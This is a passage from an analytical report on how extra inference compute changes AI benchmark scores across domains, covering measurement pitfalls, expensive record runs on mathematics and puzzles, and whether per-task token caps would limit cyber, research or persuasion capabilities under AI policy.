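The hardest group contained 42.2% of the questions that the benchmarks label as reasoning and 26.5% of those they label as perception. A difference in average gains between the two types would therefore partly reflect the share of each that is too hard to solve.

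Such a floor can occur because a model lacks a fact or a skill. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes problems on which a model keeps producing flawed or invented reasoning, so neither more samples nor its own checks help. A question may also be unsolvable because it is broken.

### Whether the gain peaks at middle difficulty

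Park and colleagues could sort the Korean exam problems by the share of examinees who got each one wrong, in yearly cohorts of roughly half a million. With reasoning on, models used about 102 more tokens for each additional point of human error rate, but the gain in accuracy was largest on problems of moderate difficulty.

*Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) found a related pattern with 32 attempts at each of many mathematics problems. The difference between single-attempt accuracy and coverage was largest on problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of attempts. The coverage formula predicts this. Going from one attempt to k attempts adds (1 − (1 − p)^k) − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this is largest when

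p = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)).

| Attempts (k) | Value of p at which the gain is largest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 32 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |

Repeated attempts help most on problems that are neither very easy nor impossible, but the difficulty at which they help most rises with the number of attempts. A benchmark that looks too hard to benefit from ten attempts may gain more than any other from a thousand.

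A peak in accuracy gains at medium difficulty is also weak evidence that compute helps most there. If extra reasoning added 0.75 to the log-odds of solving every problem, it would raise a score of 41% to 59% but a score of 90% only to 95%. The gains would peak in the middle even though compute helped equally at every level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states that inference compute helps most at medium skill, but it offers no measurements that would distinguish a real peak from this effect.

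Averages can also hide opposite patterns on easy and hard questions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* reports that gpt-oss-120b's longer answers were correct more often than its shorter ones on hard questions (53% against 48%) but less often on easy ones (85% against 92%). The model chose the lengths itself, so length may not have caused these differences.

### Difficulty in AISI's task-level regressions

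McFadyen and colleagues estimated how gains vary with difficulty inside each benchmark, though the gains came from newer models and not from larger budgets. They fitted

P(solve) = a + b·g + c·e + d·g·e.

Here g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are 1 apart, and e is the task's ease, measured as the median success rate of the other models. A model counts as solving a task if at least two of its runs succeed. The coefficient b is the gain from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average ease, and d is how much that gain changes with ease.

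| Benchmark | Tasks that every model solved | Gain on an average task | Extra gain on a task 10 points harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 4 of 12 | 63 points | 7.8 points |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 27 of 71 | 49 points | 7.6 points |
| TerminalBench | 50 of 86 | 25 points | 3.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | 19 points | 0.0 points |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | 10 points | −0.5 points |
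| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |

The figures in the last column are statistically distinguishable from zero for only the first three benchmarks. A ceiling effect explains part of this pattern. If the oldest model already solves an easy task, newer models cannot improve on it, and the formula counts this as a larger gain on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla suspects a similar effect in the gpt-oss comparison, where the smaller model may have had little left to gain on the easier benchmarks.

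The second column also gives a new reason for SWE-Bench Pro's flat compute curve. Of its 100 tasks, 71 were solved by every model, and a single run at the full budget solved about 67% on average. So nearly all of the score came from tasks every model could solve, and few of the others were close enough to being solved for more tokens to help. The flat curve may reflect this mix of tasks more than it reflects software engineering.

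The same regression could test the question directly if the budget replaced the release date. It would then predict success from the logarithm of the budget, the ease of the task, the domain, and their interactions. If the budget still helped more in mathematics than in medicine after controlling for ease, difficulty alone could not explain the difference.

### Wrong answer keys, leaked answers and unreliable judges

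When a question's answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong no matter how much compute the model uses. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and extra compute raises a model's true accuracy from 90% to 99%. The measured scores are 86.4% and 95.0%. The gain in points only falls from 9 to 8.6, but the gain in log-odds falls from 2.4 to 1.1. Log-odds are therefore least reliable near the top of the scale, where they are most useful.

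Some of the original answers in SimpleQA were wrong, which is part of the reason for the 2025 revision, SimpleQA Verified. These errors do not seem to have caused the flat curves on factual questions, since most of the curves stayed flat on the revised set.

Leaked questions can distort a curve too, so Park and colleagues checked whether the Korean exams were in models' training data. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, two months before the latest exam in the set. Its accuracy did not fall on that exam, and reasoning helped at least as much on the older ones. This is some evidence against leakage, though a single year's exam is a small sample.

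Judges also introduce errors. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, had five language models grade the same answers to 820 reasoning problems, and the judges' average scores differed by up to 8.2 points. A lenient judge has little effect on the measured gain from compute if it grades the answers at every budget. If one judge grades the low-budget answers and another the high-budget ones, the difference between the judges could exceed the effect of compute. A judge that rejects correct answers shrinks the measured gains. AISI's judge rejected 12% of correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, which would turn a true gain of 10 points into about 8.8 if the rejections were evenly spread.

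Failed runs can reverse the order of two settings. In the same study, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at extra-high effort failed, which pushed its raw average below the average at high effort. When Patel and colleagues treated failed attempts as missing data, extra-high effort came out ahead. Excluding failures is right when the cause is a server fault. But if an attempt fails because long reasoning used up the space for the answer, the extra compute caused the failure, and excluding the failure overstates the higher setting's performance.

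### How to compare domains fairly

A fair comparison between domains matches individual tasks by how often the model solves them at a low budget. Matching average scores is not enough, as the two invented sets that both start at 50% show. The tester should match tasks using one batch of low-budget runs and use a separate batch as the baseline, because reusing the same runs can create a false gain. Suppose a model solves each of many tasks 30% of the time at a low budget, and the tester keeps only the tasks the model failed in one run. A second run at the same budget would solve 30% of them, an apparent gain of 30 points with no extra compute.

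Problems can instead be matched by how hard they are for people, which has the advantage of being known before any model takes the test. But on the Korean exam, examinees' error rates explained only 27% of the variation in models' accuracy across problems when the models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they used it. Problems that are equally hard for people can therefore differ widely in difficulty for models.

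Token budgets should start low enough that the model often fails. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse, mostly because the lower limit had cut answers off. In another test, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse, so a study that began at 1,024 tokens would have found no benefit.

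Once a benchmark saturates, it needs harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on the Korean exam at high effort, which leaves two wrong answers out of 339. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that a test question gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of passing it. In the Rasch model, the information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of success, so one question with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as five with a 95% chance. The paper describes tests that choose each new question to match the model's ability as estimated so far. The added tasks must still be solvable at some compute budget, because questions that current models always fail can't show the effect of compute either.

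To put runs that covered different problems on a common scale, Patel and colleagues fitted a statistical model related to the Rasch model to results from 53 combinations of AI model and setting. Several model families gained 0.6 to 0.9 in log-odds between their lowest and highest thinking levels. The leading models differed much less on knowledge-heavy topics, such as biology and chemistry, than on other kinds of problem.

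Results for each task matter as well as averages, because a higher effort setting can fail tasks that a lower one solved, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found. Token counts for each success also help in judging a token cap. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) compared the fewest output tokens used in a successful attempt at each of 217 hard command-line tasks and 129 easier ones. The median was 24,829 tokens for the hard tasks and 12,388 for the easier ones. Some of that difference may arise because hard tasks have fewer successes, and so fewer chances of a short one.

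### Mathematics and recall after these corrections

Ma and Hewitt's results for gpt-oss-20b come close to a matched comparison, because without reasoning the model scored almost the same on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, as on the MATH problems.

| Test | Without → with reasoning | Points | Log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 24.6% → 30.7% | 6.1 | 0.31 | 8% |
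| TriviaQA (facts) | 45.2% → 60.1% | 14.9 | 0.60 | 27% |
| MATH | 25.9% → 80.9% | 55.0 | 2.49 | 74% |

The score on MATH rose about nine times as much as the score on Natural Questions in points, and about eight times as much in log-odds, so the starting scores cannot explain the difference. The compute was not matched, since the model reasoned only briefly on the factual questions and probably for longer on MATH. But in experiments by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, reasoning more than eight times as long seldom raised accuracy on factual questions, so longer reasoning would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

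For repeated attempts, much less of the gap between mathematics and facts remains when gains are measured in log-odds. When Ge and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Qwen3-1.7B from 1 to 128, coverage rose by 41 points in mathematics and 15 on facts, or 1.84 and 1.11 in log-odds. After training, the gains were 31 and 20 points, or 1.37 and 1.31 in log-odds. On this scale, extra attempts by the trained model turned up correct facts nearly as readily as correct solutions, though a user would still have to pick out the correct facts.

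The remaining difference in ordinary accuracy is largely a floor effect. Accuracy curves on SimpleQA are flat mainly because models lack or cannot retrieve the facts it tests, many of which were chosen to be difficult. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that models may gain little on simple factual questions because they already answer most of them, but GPT-5 reached only about 41% on SimpleQA. On the ordinary Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning removed more than half of the frontier models' failures, not far from the 74% it removed on MATH.

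Removing questions about facts that models never learned from a recall benchmark would make recall look much more like mathematics, but it would also remove a real property of the domain, because people do ask models about such facts. Broken questions are different because they don't measure recall.

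## Single expensive runs and what they show

Controlled experiments usually stop at budgets that a team can afford to repeat hundreds of times. McFadyen and colleagues stopped at 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, where the newer models were generally still improving. Some evidence about larger budgets comes from record runs, in which a company or research group spends far more than usual on a few hard tasks. Like a medical report on a single patient, these runs can show that a result is possible, but not how often it occurs.

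### OpenAI's o3 preview on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two compute settings.

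| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 | 87.5% |

Each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so all the extra compute went into running more samples in parallel. As a result, the time per puzzle rose only about tenfold while compute rose about 172-fold. The score gained about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the number of failures fell by almost half. ARC Prize could only presume that a second model judged the candidates to choose o3's answer.

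The dollar figures are estimates, because ARC Prize priced the tokens at the rate of a later product. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites this result as a 10,000-fold increase in compute without a plateau. But that range starts with o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, so most of it compares different models. There are only two data points for o3 itself, too few to show whether its curve was about to flatten. On a public set of 400 puzzles that people find straightforward, o3 still failed about 9% at the high setting. Its samples for those puzzles may have contained no correct answer, or the system may have picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

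ARC Prize already considered the benchmark close to saturation in 2024. It has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle, nearly 9,000 times cheaper than o3's high setting. An extreme budget for one model can therefore be a poor guide to what a later model needs. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer and harder version, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard set-up.

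### The unit-distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. In 1946, Erdős found a grid arrangement that does slightly better, and he conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows like n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows.

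OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems. Using ideas from algebraic number theory, the model constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote and verified a shorter version. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) presents that version with reflections on it.

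OpenAI did not publish the cost of the run. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates it from the 120-page summary of the model's reasoning. If the full reasoning was 20 times as long as the summary, the model used at most 2 million tokens, which would cost $100 at $50 per million tokens, or $540 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the cost scales with it. *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (EPRINC, 2026) says the run took about 32 hours and cost about $1,000, but does not explain where the figures come from. These estimates cover one successful run. If one run in ten succeeds, a solution costs ten times as much on average.

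After checking the proof, OpenAI measured and published how often its models solved the problem at different amounts of inference compute. Most record runs lack such data. Rybin compared the resulting curve with repeated sampling and concluded that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster. Repeated sampling is a useful baseline because doubling the number of independent attempts can at most double the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 3.96%. A single attempt of twice the length would do better if it succeeded 6% of the time.

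Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that persistence helped because AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". Few people would have pursued such a laborious construction without an early sign that it would work.

The curve gives a success rate for this problem, but OpenAI chose the problem because a model had already solved it. Suppose a company tries 100 problems once each, and the model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten of them and a 0.1% chance of solving each of the other 90. The company should expect about one success, with about a 92% share of expected successes coming from the group of ten. If it then reruns the model many times on a problem it solved, it will probably measure a success rate of about 10%, though the average across all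 100 problems is 1.1%. The new runs correct for luck in the first success, but not for the selection of a problem that the model was probably more likely to solve than most.

A newer or larger model may not have been essential. According to the summary of *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), a No Priors podcast episode with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the publicly available GPT-5.5 can also disprove the conjecture with enough compute and suitable scaffolding (software that organises the model's work). This is weaker evidence than the original result, because anyone who builds such scaffolding now knows that the conjecture is false. Brown also says that some models can work productively for weeks before their progress levels off, which is too long for routine testing.

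### Sixty-eight open problems under one budget

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures, chosen in advance, that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

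A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the set, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's attempts at the full set cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution counting the failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom set Astra's budget using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's were not yet public. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so its failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 instead of the intended $300. To correct for this, they counted only solutions that cost no more than $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of Erdős's problem 1, a question from 1931. They could not correct for any effect of the budget display on Astra's work. When Astra had actually spent $300, the display showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

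Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68. The cost of each solution shows how many attempts had succeeded by a given amount of spending:

| Problems | Attempts | Solved by $100 | Solved by $200 | Solved by $300 | Solved at any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
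| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 548 and 571 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Cheaper experiments miss this part of the curve. With a limit of $100 per attempt, only problem 74 would have been solved, and with $300, only 74 and 126. The most expensive solution, a second disproof of problem 1, cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. The attempts differed in budget and set-up, so the table doesn't show a proper compute curve, but every solution to the three problems in its last row cost more than $300.

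Larger budgets were also worse value. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The roughly $200,000 spent beyond the benchmark run added three solved problems, though some of it went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. The benchmark run had already solved one of the three, problem 1, but at a cost above the limit.

Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1.7%. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves about 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt, and asks whether it can solve 0.4% of them reliably or has a 0.4% chance of solving any of them. If it has a 0.4% chance on every problem, 250 attempts at each would solve about 63% of them. If it can solve only 0.4% of them reliably, more attempts would add almost nothing. Rybin leans towards this second explanation,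 and Astra's results mostly agree, since it solved problems 74 and 126 every time and most of the others never. But Astra made only two to five attempts at each problem, so it could still have a moderate chance of solving some of those it failed. If it had a 20% chance of solving a problem, Astra would fail all three of three attempts about half the time.

Others soon solved some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve at these budgets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, so others had solved 12 that Astra had not. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. A better model, a larger budget or both could explain them.

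The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores as well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance proof, which takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof uses. A model on a $300 budget could find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it.

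### Failures that nobody reports

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the problem with most announcements of this kind: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 are an example. An internal version of Astra solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. The software developer Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

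The number of problems OpenAI tried is missing. It doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it could greatly change what they show about the model's success rate and cost. If OpenAI tried only those ten problems, the model solved all of them for at most $20,000 in total. If it tried 1,000 at $2,000 each, the success rate was 1% and each solution cost $200,000.

The typical cost of a success is uncertain when only one run has succeeded. Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost between $47 and $271, and a report on only one of them would not have shown that range.

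Results are less impressive but more useful when researchers try many problems and report their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose proof-search agent tried all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It resolved nine, or 2.5%. That rate does not carry over to the 68 in Bloom's selection, because the 353 statements were easier on average and some were only parts or variants of a problem.

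### Why the records are in mathematics, puzzles and code

The o3 run was on puzzles, the Erdős runs were in mathematics, and the 19-day MirrorCode run was in software. Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview, but cryptography is also a mixture of mathematics and code.

The domains may explain this. Ord argues that extra inference compute helps most where people can check a solution objectively, and OpenAI gives the same reason for testing its models on mathematics. But the choice of where to spend money also matters, even within mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes have been on Erdős problems. Many of these are in combinatorics, but Rybin doubts that language models are much better at combinatorics than at other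 mathematics. He attributes the difference in results mainly to the far greater attention that the Erdős catalogue receives.

Easy checking also affects which successes become public. When Lean accepts a proof of an open conjecture, a company knows immediately that it has a result to announce. If a $5,000 run produced an unusually good treatment plan, nobody would notice until a panel of doctors compared it with plans from cheaper runs, and the doctors might disagree. The lack of famous expensive runs in medicine or law is therefore weak evidence that compute does not help there. It is also unclear how much compute anyone has applied to such tasks, since the HealthBench runs without feedback in AISI's experiment all ended before they reached their cap.

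## Which capabilities an inference cap would hold down

An inference cap lowers performance only on tasks where a model would use more compute than the cap allows and perform better as a result. A model answering a factual question usually stops after a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so a cap of a million tokens would not affect it. On HealthBench, models with budgets of 10 million tokens gained almost nothing after the first 16,000. The table shows what mainly limits performance on each kind of task and how a cap of about a million tokens would affect it.

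| Kind of task | What mainly limits performance | Effect of the cap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level mathematics and formal proof | Length of the search, sometimes a missing idea | Removes many of the hardest results | High on direction, low on size |
| Contest problems with short answers | Very little for leading models | None | High |
| Software with reliable tests | Search, then skills the model lacks | Lowers scores | Medium |
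| Long agentic tasks | Number of steps and accumulated mistakes | Puts the longest tasks out of reach | High |
| Closed-book facts | Facts the model never stored or cannot retrieve | Almost none | High |
| Questions answered with a search tool | How much the model can read | Some loss, size unknown | Low |
| Medical advice and writing | Telling better drafts from worse ones | No measured loss | Low to medium |
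| Persuasion | Message length and choice of reply | None | Medium |
| Machine-learning research | Noisy feedback and compute for experiments | Probably loses the larger improvements | Low |

Confidence is high where theory and experiments agree, as on closed-book facts. It is lower for advice and writing because judges may miss real improvements, and because AISI's HealthBench runs without feedback all stopped long before their cap. The main evidence for machine-learning research is METR's speedrun experiment, which ran each model once on one problem.

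### A cap of one million tokens per task

Suppose a rule allows one million tokens per task and counts everything the model reads and writes, as McFadyen and colleagues do. Scores at that budget have been measured for only a few tasks, so the table also includes estimates. The scores are averages over the six models in the AISI experiment.

| Task | At a large budget | At 1 million tokens | Basis |
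|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 63% at 10 million | 51% | Measured, 12 problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% at 5 million | About 37% | Interpolated |
| TerminalBench | 66% at 10 million | 53–57% | Estimated |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% at 30 million | About 54% | Estimated |
| HealthBench | Flat up to 10 million | At most 0.3 points lower | Measured |
| Short cyber tasks, frontier time horizon | 14 hours at 50 million | About 1 hour | Extrapolated |
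| The Last Ones, a 20-hour cyber range | Completed by the best models | Not completed | No success below 30 million |
| Formal proof, machine-learning research | – | Unknown | Results are in dollars or chip time |
| Closed-book facts, writing, persuasion | – | No loss expected | Typical use is far below the cap |

The estimated loss on Humanity's Last Exam is 6.3 × log10(5), or 4.4 points, assuming that the average gain of 6.3 points per tenfold increase in tokens holds between 1 million and 5 million tokens. The true loss is probably smaller, because five of the six models had levelled off before 5 million tokens when they worked without feedback.

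The two software estimates use AISI's later figure of a 25% gain between 1 million and 10 million tokens, treated as a relative gain. The higher TerminalBench figure instead assumes the models would keep gaining 9.2 points per tenfold increase, as they did near their cap.

AISI measured a cyber horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One million tokens is below that range, but if the same power law holds there, the horizon would be 2 × 0.4^0.65, or about 1.1 hours.

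Prices give a rough idea of which record runs would exceed a cap of a million tokens. Rybin assumed a price of $50 per million tokens for the unit-distance proof. At that price, almost none of Astra's 14 solutions to open Erdős problems would fit under the cap, since each cost at least $47 and only two cost less than $100. Rebuilding gotree cost $251, so it also used more than a million tokens unless the average price was above $251 per million.

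Most of these losses are probably somewhat too large, because an agent that knew its limit might submit sooner.

The effect also depends on what the rule counts. Under a cap of a million total tokens, the imaginary agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step could take 31 steps. If the rule counted only new text, it could take 500. Rereading uses much less computation when the provider has stored the results of earlier processing, so a count of all tokens overstates the compute of a long run. A rule could give each kind of token its own weight. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already report stored input and reasoning tokens separately.

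### Capabilities that worry policymakers

**Long cyber operations** depend on inference compute more clearly than any other capability of concern, because an intrusion into a company network takes many steps. A cap of a million tokens would stop operations like the one The Last Ones simulates, at least within one run. It would still allow many tasks of up to about an hour, which may include finding a single weakness in a program. Price does not limit this capability in the same way, since an average attempt under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10.

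**Automated research.** How much automated research depends on inference compute varies with the kind of research. In mathematics, the most valuable results come from long searches, and a cap would prevent many of them. In machine learning, a cap on tokens would limit how many ideas an agent could generate and analyse, but would not count the compute its experiments use. Even so, a tight cap would probably prevent the newer models' larger gains, since they were still improving when spending reached thousands of dollars in METR's speedrun test.

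A cap on customers' inference would also miss research inside the companies that build the models. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU's rules call for oversight only once a company places a model on the EU market. A developer could therefore use vast amounts of inference to improve its next model before regulators learned much about it.

Ord argues that inference scaling could help someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. More models could reach the required level if the user pays for enough compute. The experiments on factual questions suggest that this is a weak example if the task is mainly recall, because large amounts of extra compute improve recall only a little.

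Ord's argument is stronger for the parts of such a project that require long problem-solving, such as planning a procedure or working out why it failed. The closest measured curve is probably the one for Humanity's Last Exam, where the cap would lower scores by a few points. None of AISI's seven benchmarks directly covers hazardous biology or chemistry, so the size of the effect is unknown.

**Persuasion.** A cap of a million tokens per task would let a system choose among many candidate replies. Writing 20 candidates of about 400 tokens for each of seven replies would take 56,000 tokens, and the total would stay well below a million even if the system reread the conversation for every candidate. A campaign needs many conversations, so a limit on an account's total use could restrict its scale, but a cap on each task would not.

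### Where a cap would fail

**Newer models do more within the same budget.** This matters most for short cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the output tokens models needed for the cyber tasks they could solve fell by about three quarters between April 2025 and April 2026. They found no clear change on FrontierMath. AISI's cyber horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate it would rise from 2 hours to 14 in about 13 months. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would therefore delay the 14-hour horizon by about a year.

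On cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, scores rose more steeply with compute for newer models than for older ones. A cap can therefore reduce a newer model's performance by more than an older model's and still leave the newer model more capable than any older model was. For safety, the capability that remains under the cap matters more than the size of the loss.

A cap in dollars would loosen faster than one in tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, fell by a median of about 73-fold a year, and quotes an estimate by Scher that the price of a token fell about 82-fold a year. These rates are very uncertain, but their similarity suggests that most of the saving came from cheaper tokens rather than from using fewer of them.

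**Training can replace part of the inference.** Ord's earlier essay gives a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute:

effective scale = log10(pre-training compute) + 0.7 × log10(inference compute).

By this rule, cutting inference from 10 million tokens to 1 million lowers capability by 0.7 on the scale, which a developer could make up for with about five times as much pre-training. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula, because the benefit of inference depends on the task. Extra training substitutes well for inference on mathematics and science questions, and on medical questions it adds more than inference does. It substitutes less well on long agentic tasks, where even a better-trained agent needs a minimum number of steps.

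AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how far training can make up for a cap. During training, the program searched ahead by calling its network thousands of times, and the network learned to predict the moves the search chose. The final version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, according to Ord, who puts the best human players in the low 3,000s. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with it. A ban on search would have reduced the program from superhuman to professional strength.

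It is unclear whether this method works as well for language models. Ord notes that nobody had shown it on that scale by October 2025 and that it may work only in some domains, such as mathematics and programming.

**Search tools supply facts**, so a capped model that has them may know more than an uncapped model that doesn't. A cap therefore does especially little to limit hazardous knowledge, which probably depends more on access to documents than on the token budget. The cap still limits research that needs many sources. If each document adds 10,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record after each one, it will have processed a million tokens by the fourteenth document. If it keeps only short notes, it can read close to a hundred documents for the same total. Search matters less in mathematics, unless someone has already published the solution.

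**A result that takes a lot of compute to find can serve many people.** Someone who finds a proof with a billion tokens can publish it, and a reader or a proof checker needs far less compute to use it. The same is true of a software tool or a newly found weakness in a widely used program, at least until its maintainers fix it. A cap prevents such results only if it also covers the few actors with enough compute to find them. It is more effective where each use needs new computation, as when an intruder has to explore each company's network separately or a persuader has to answer each person's objections.

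Developers can also have a model solve many problems using a lot of inference compute, then train a new model to give similar answers with little reasoning. This suits mathematics and programming best, because the new model needs reliable answers to learn from.

**Users can split a task.** Agents in the AISI experiment replaced their record with a summary at 130,000 tokens and carried on. A user could give such a summary and the agent's files to a new run, which would lose little more than the agent loses by summarising. This method could therefore get around a per-run cap on the long software and cyber tasks that the cap restricts most. To prevent it, a provider would have to recognise which runs belong to the same task, even when the user spreads them over several accounts.

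Independent attempts are a less effective way around the cap on long tasks, because each attempt starts from scratch. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed budget over ten runs tended to help newer models less than older ones on all five of their main benchmarks. This trend is tentative because it is based on only six models.

### Positions on inference compute in AI policy

Existing rules are mostly based on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Inference scaling is a problem for such rules because it could make a model trained below the threshold as capable as one trained above it.

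In his earlier essay, Ord says that scaled-up inference threatens to break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. In his later report, he says that it complicates the approach but that regulators need not abandon it. Models with more training compute also gain from inference, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold, and the gains from current inference methods often plateau.

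The later report suggests three changes:

- Regulators should take inference into account when they assess a model's risk, and should not rely on how it performs without reasoning.
- A lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, could apply to models with extra training that prepares them to use a lot of inference.
- Regulators could classify models by what they can do in tests with large inference budgets.

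None of these limits inference itself. In the earlier essay, Ord gives a reason for caution about doing so. Current thresholds regulate models, which a regulator can identify once, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person used the model. Ord calls this a different and harder kind of rule, and a cap on tokens per task would be one.

In a post, Ruiloba Portilla defends the training compute limits in MIRI's proposed international agreement. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. It would also prohibit post-training, the further training that follows the main run, above 10^23 FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the limits still work because models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget and extra inference eventually stops helping.

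The two writers almost agree on the exchange rate between training and inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. His rule of thumb gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, and Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4 tenfolds of inference per tenfold of training is the inverse of 0.7. They disagree about whether a model can keep benefiting from extra inference up to a 10,000-fold increase. In the pooled data, performance plateaus well before that, but mostly for single answers to scientific and mathematical questions. AISI's cyber curves were mostly still rising at 50 million tokens. A training threshold therefore looks more reliable as a limit on single answers than on long agentic work.

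Ruiloba Portilla is less reassured about developers who use inference to produce training data. The cost of good reasoning examples is falling quickly, so a model below the threshold could improve through repeated rounds of generating data and training on it. Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence for such a loop circumstantial.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects rules based on the scale of pre-training to lose force as companies rely more on reasoning at inference. The essay proposes more transparency and the monitoring of several inputs, including data and inference compute. Monitoring would show regulators who was running very large searches but would not stop them, so regulators would not have to choose one cap for every domain, which is difficult.

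### Limits already in force

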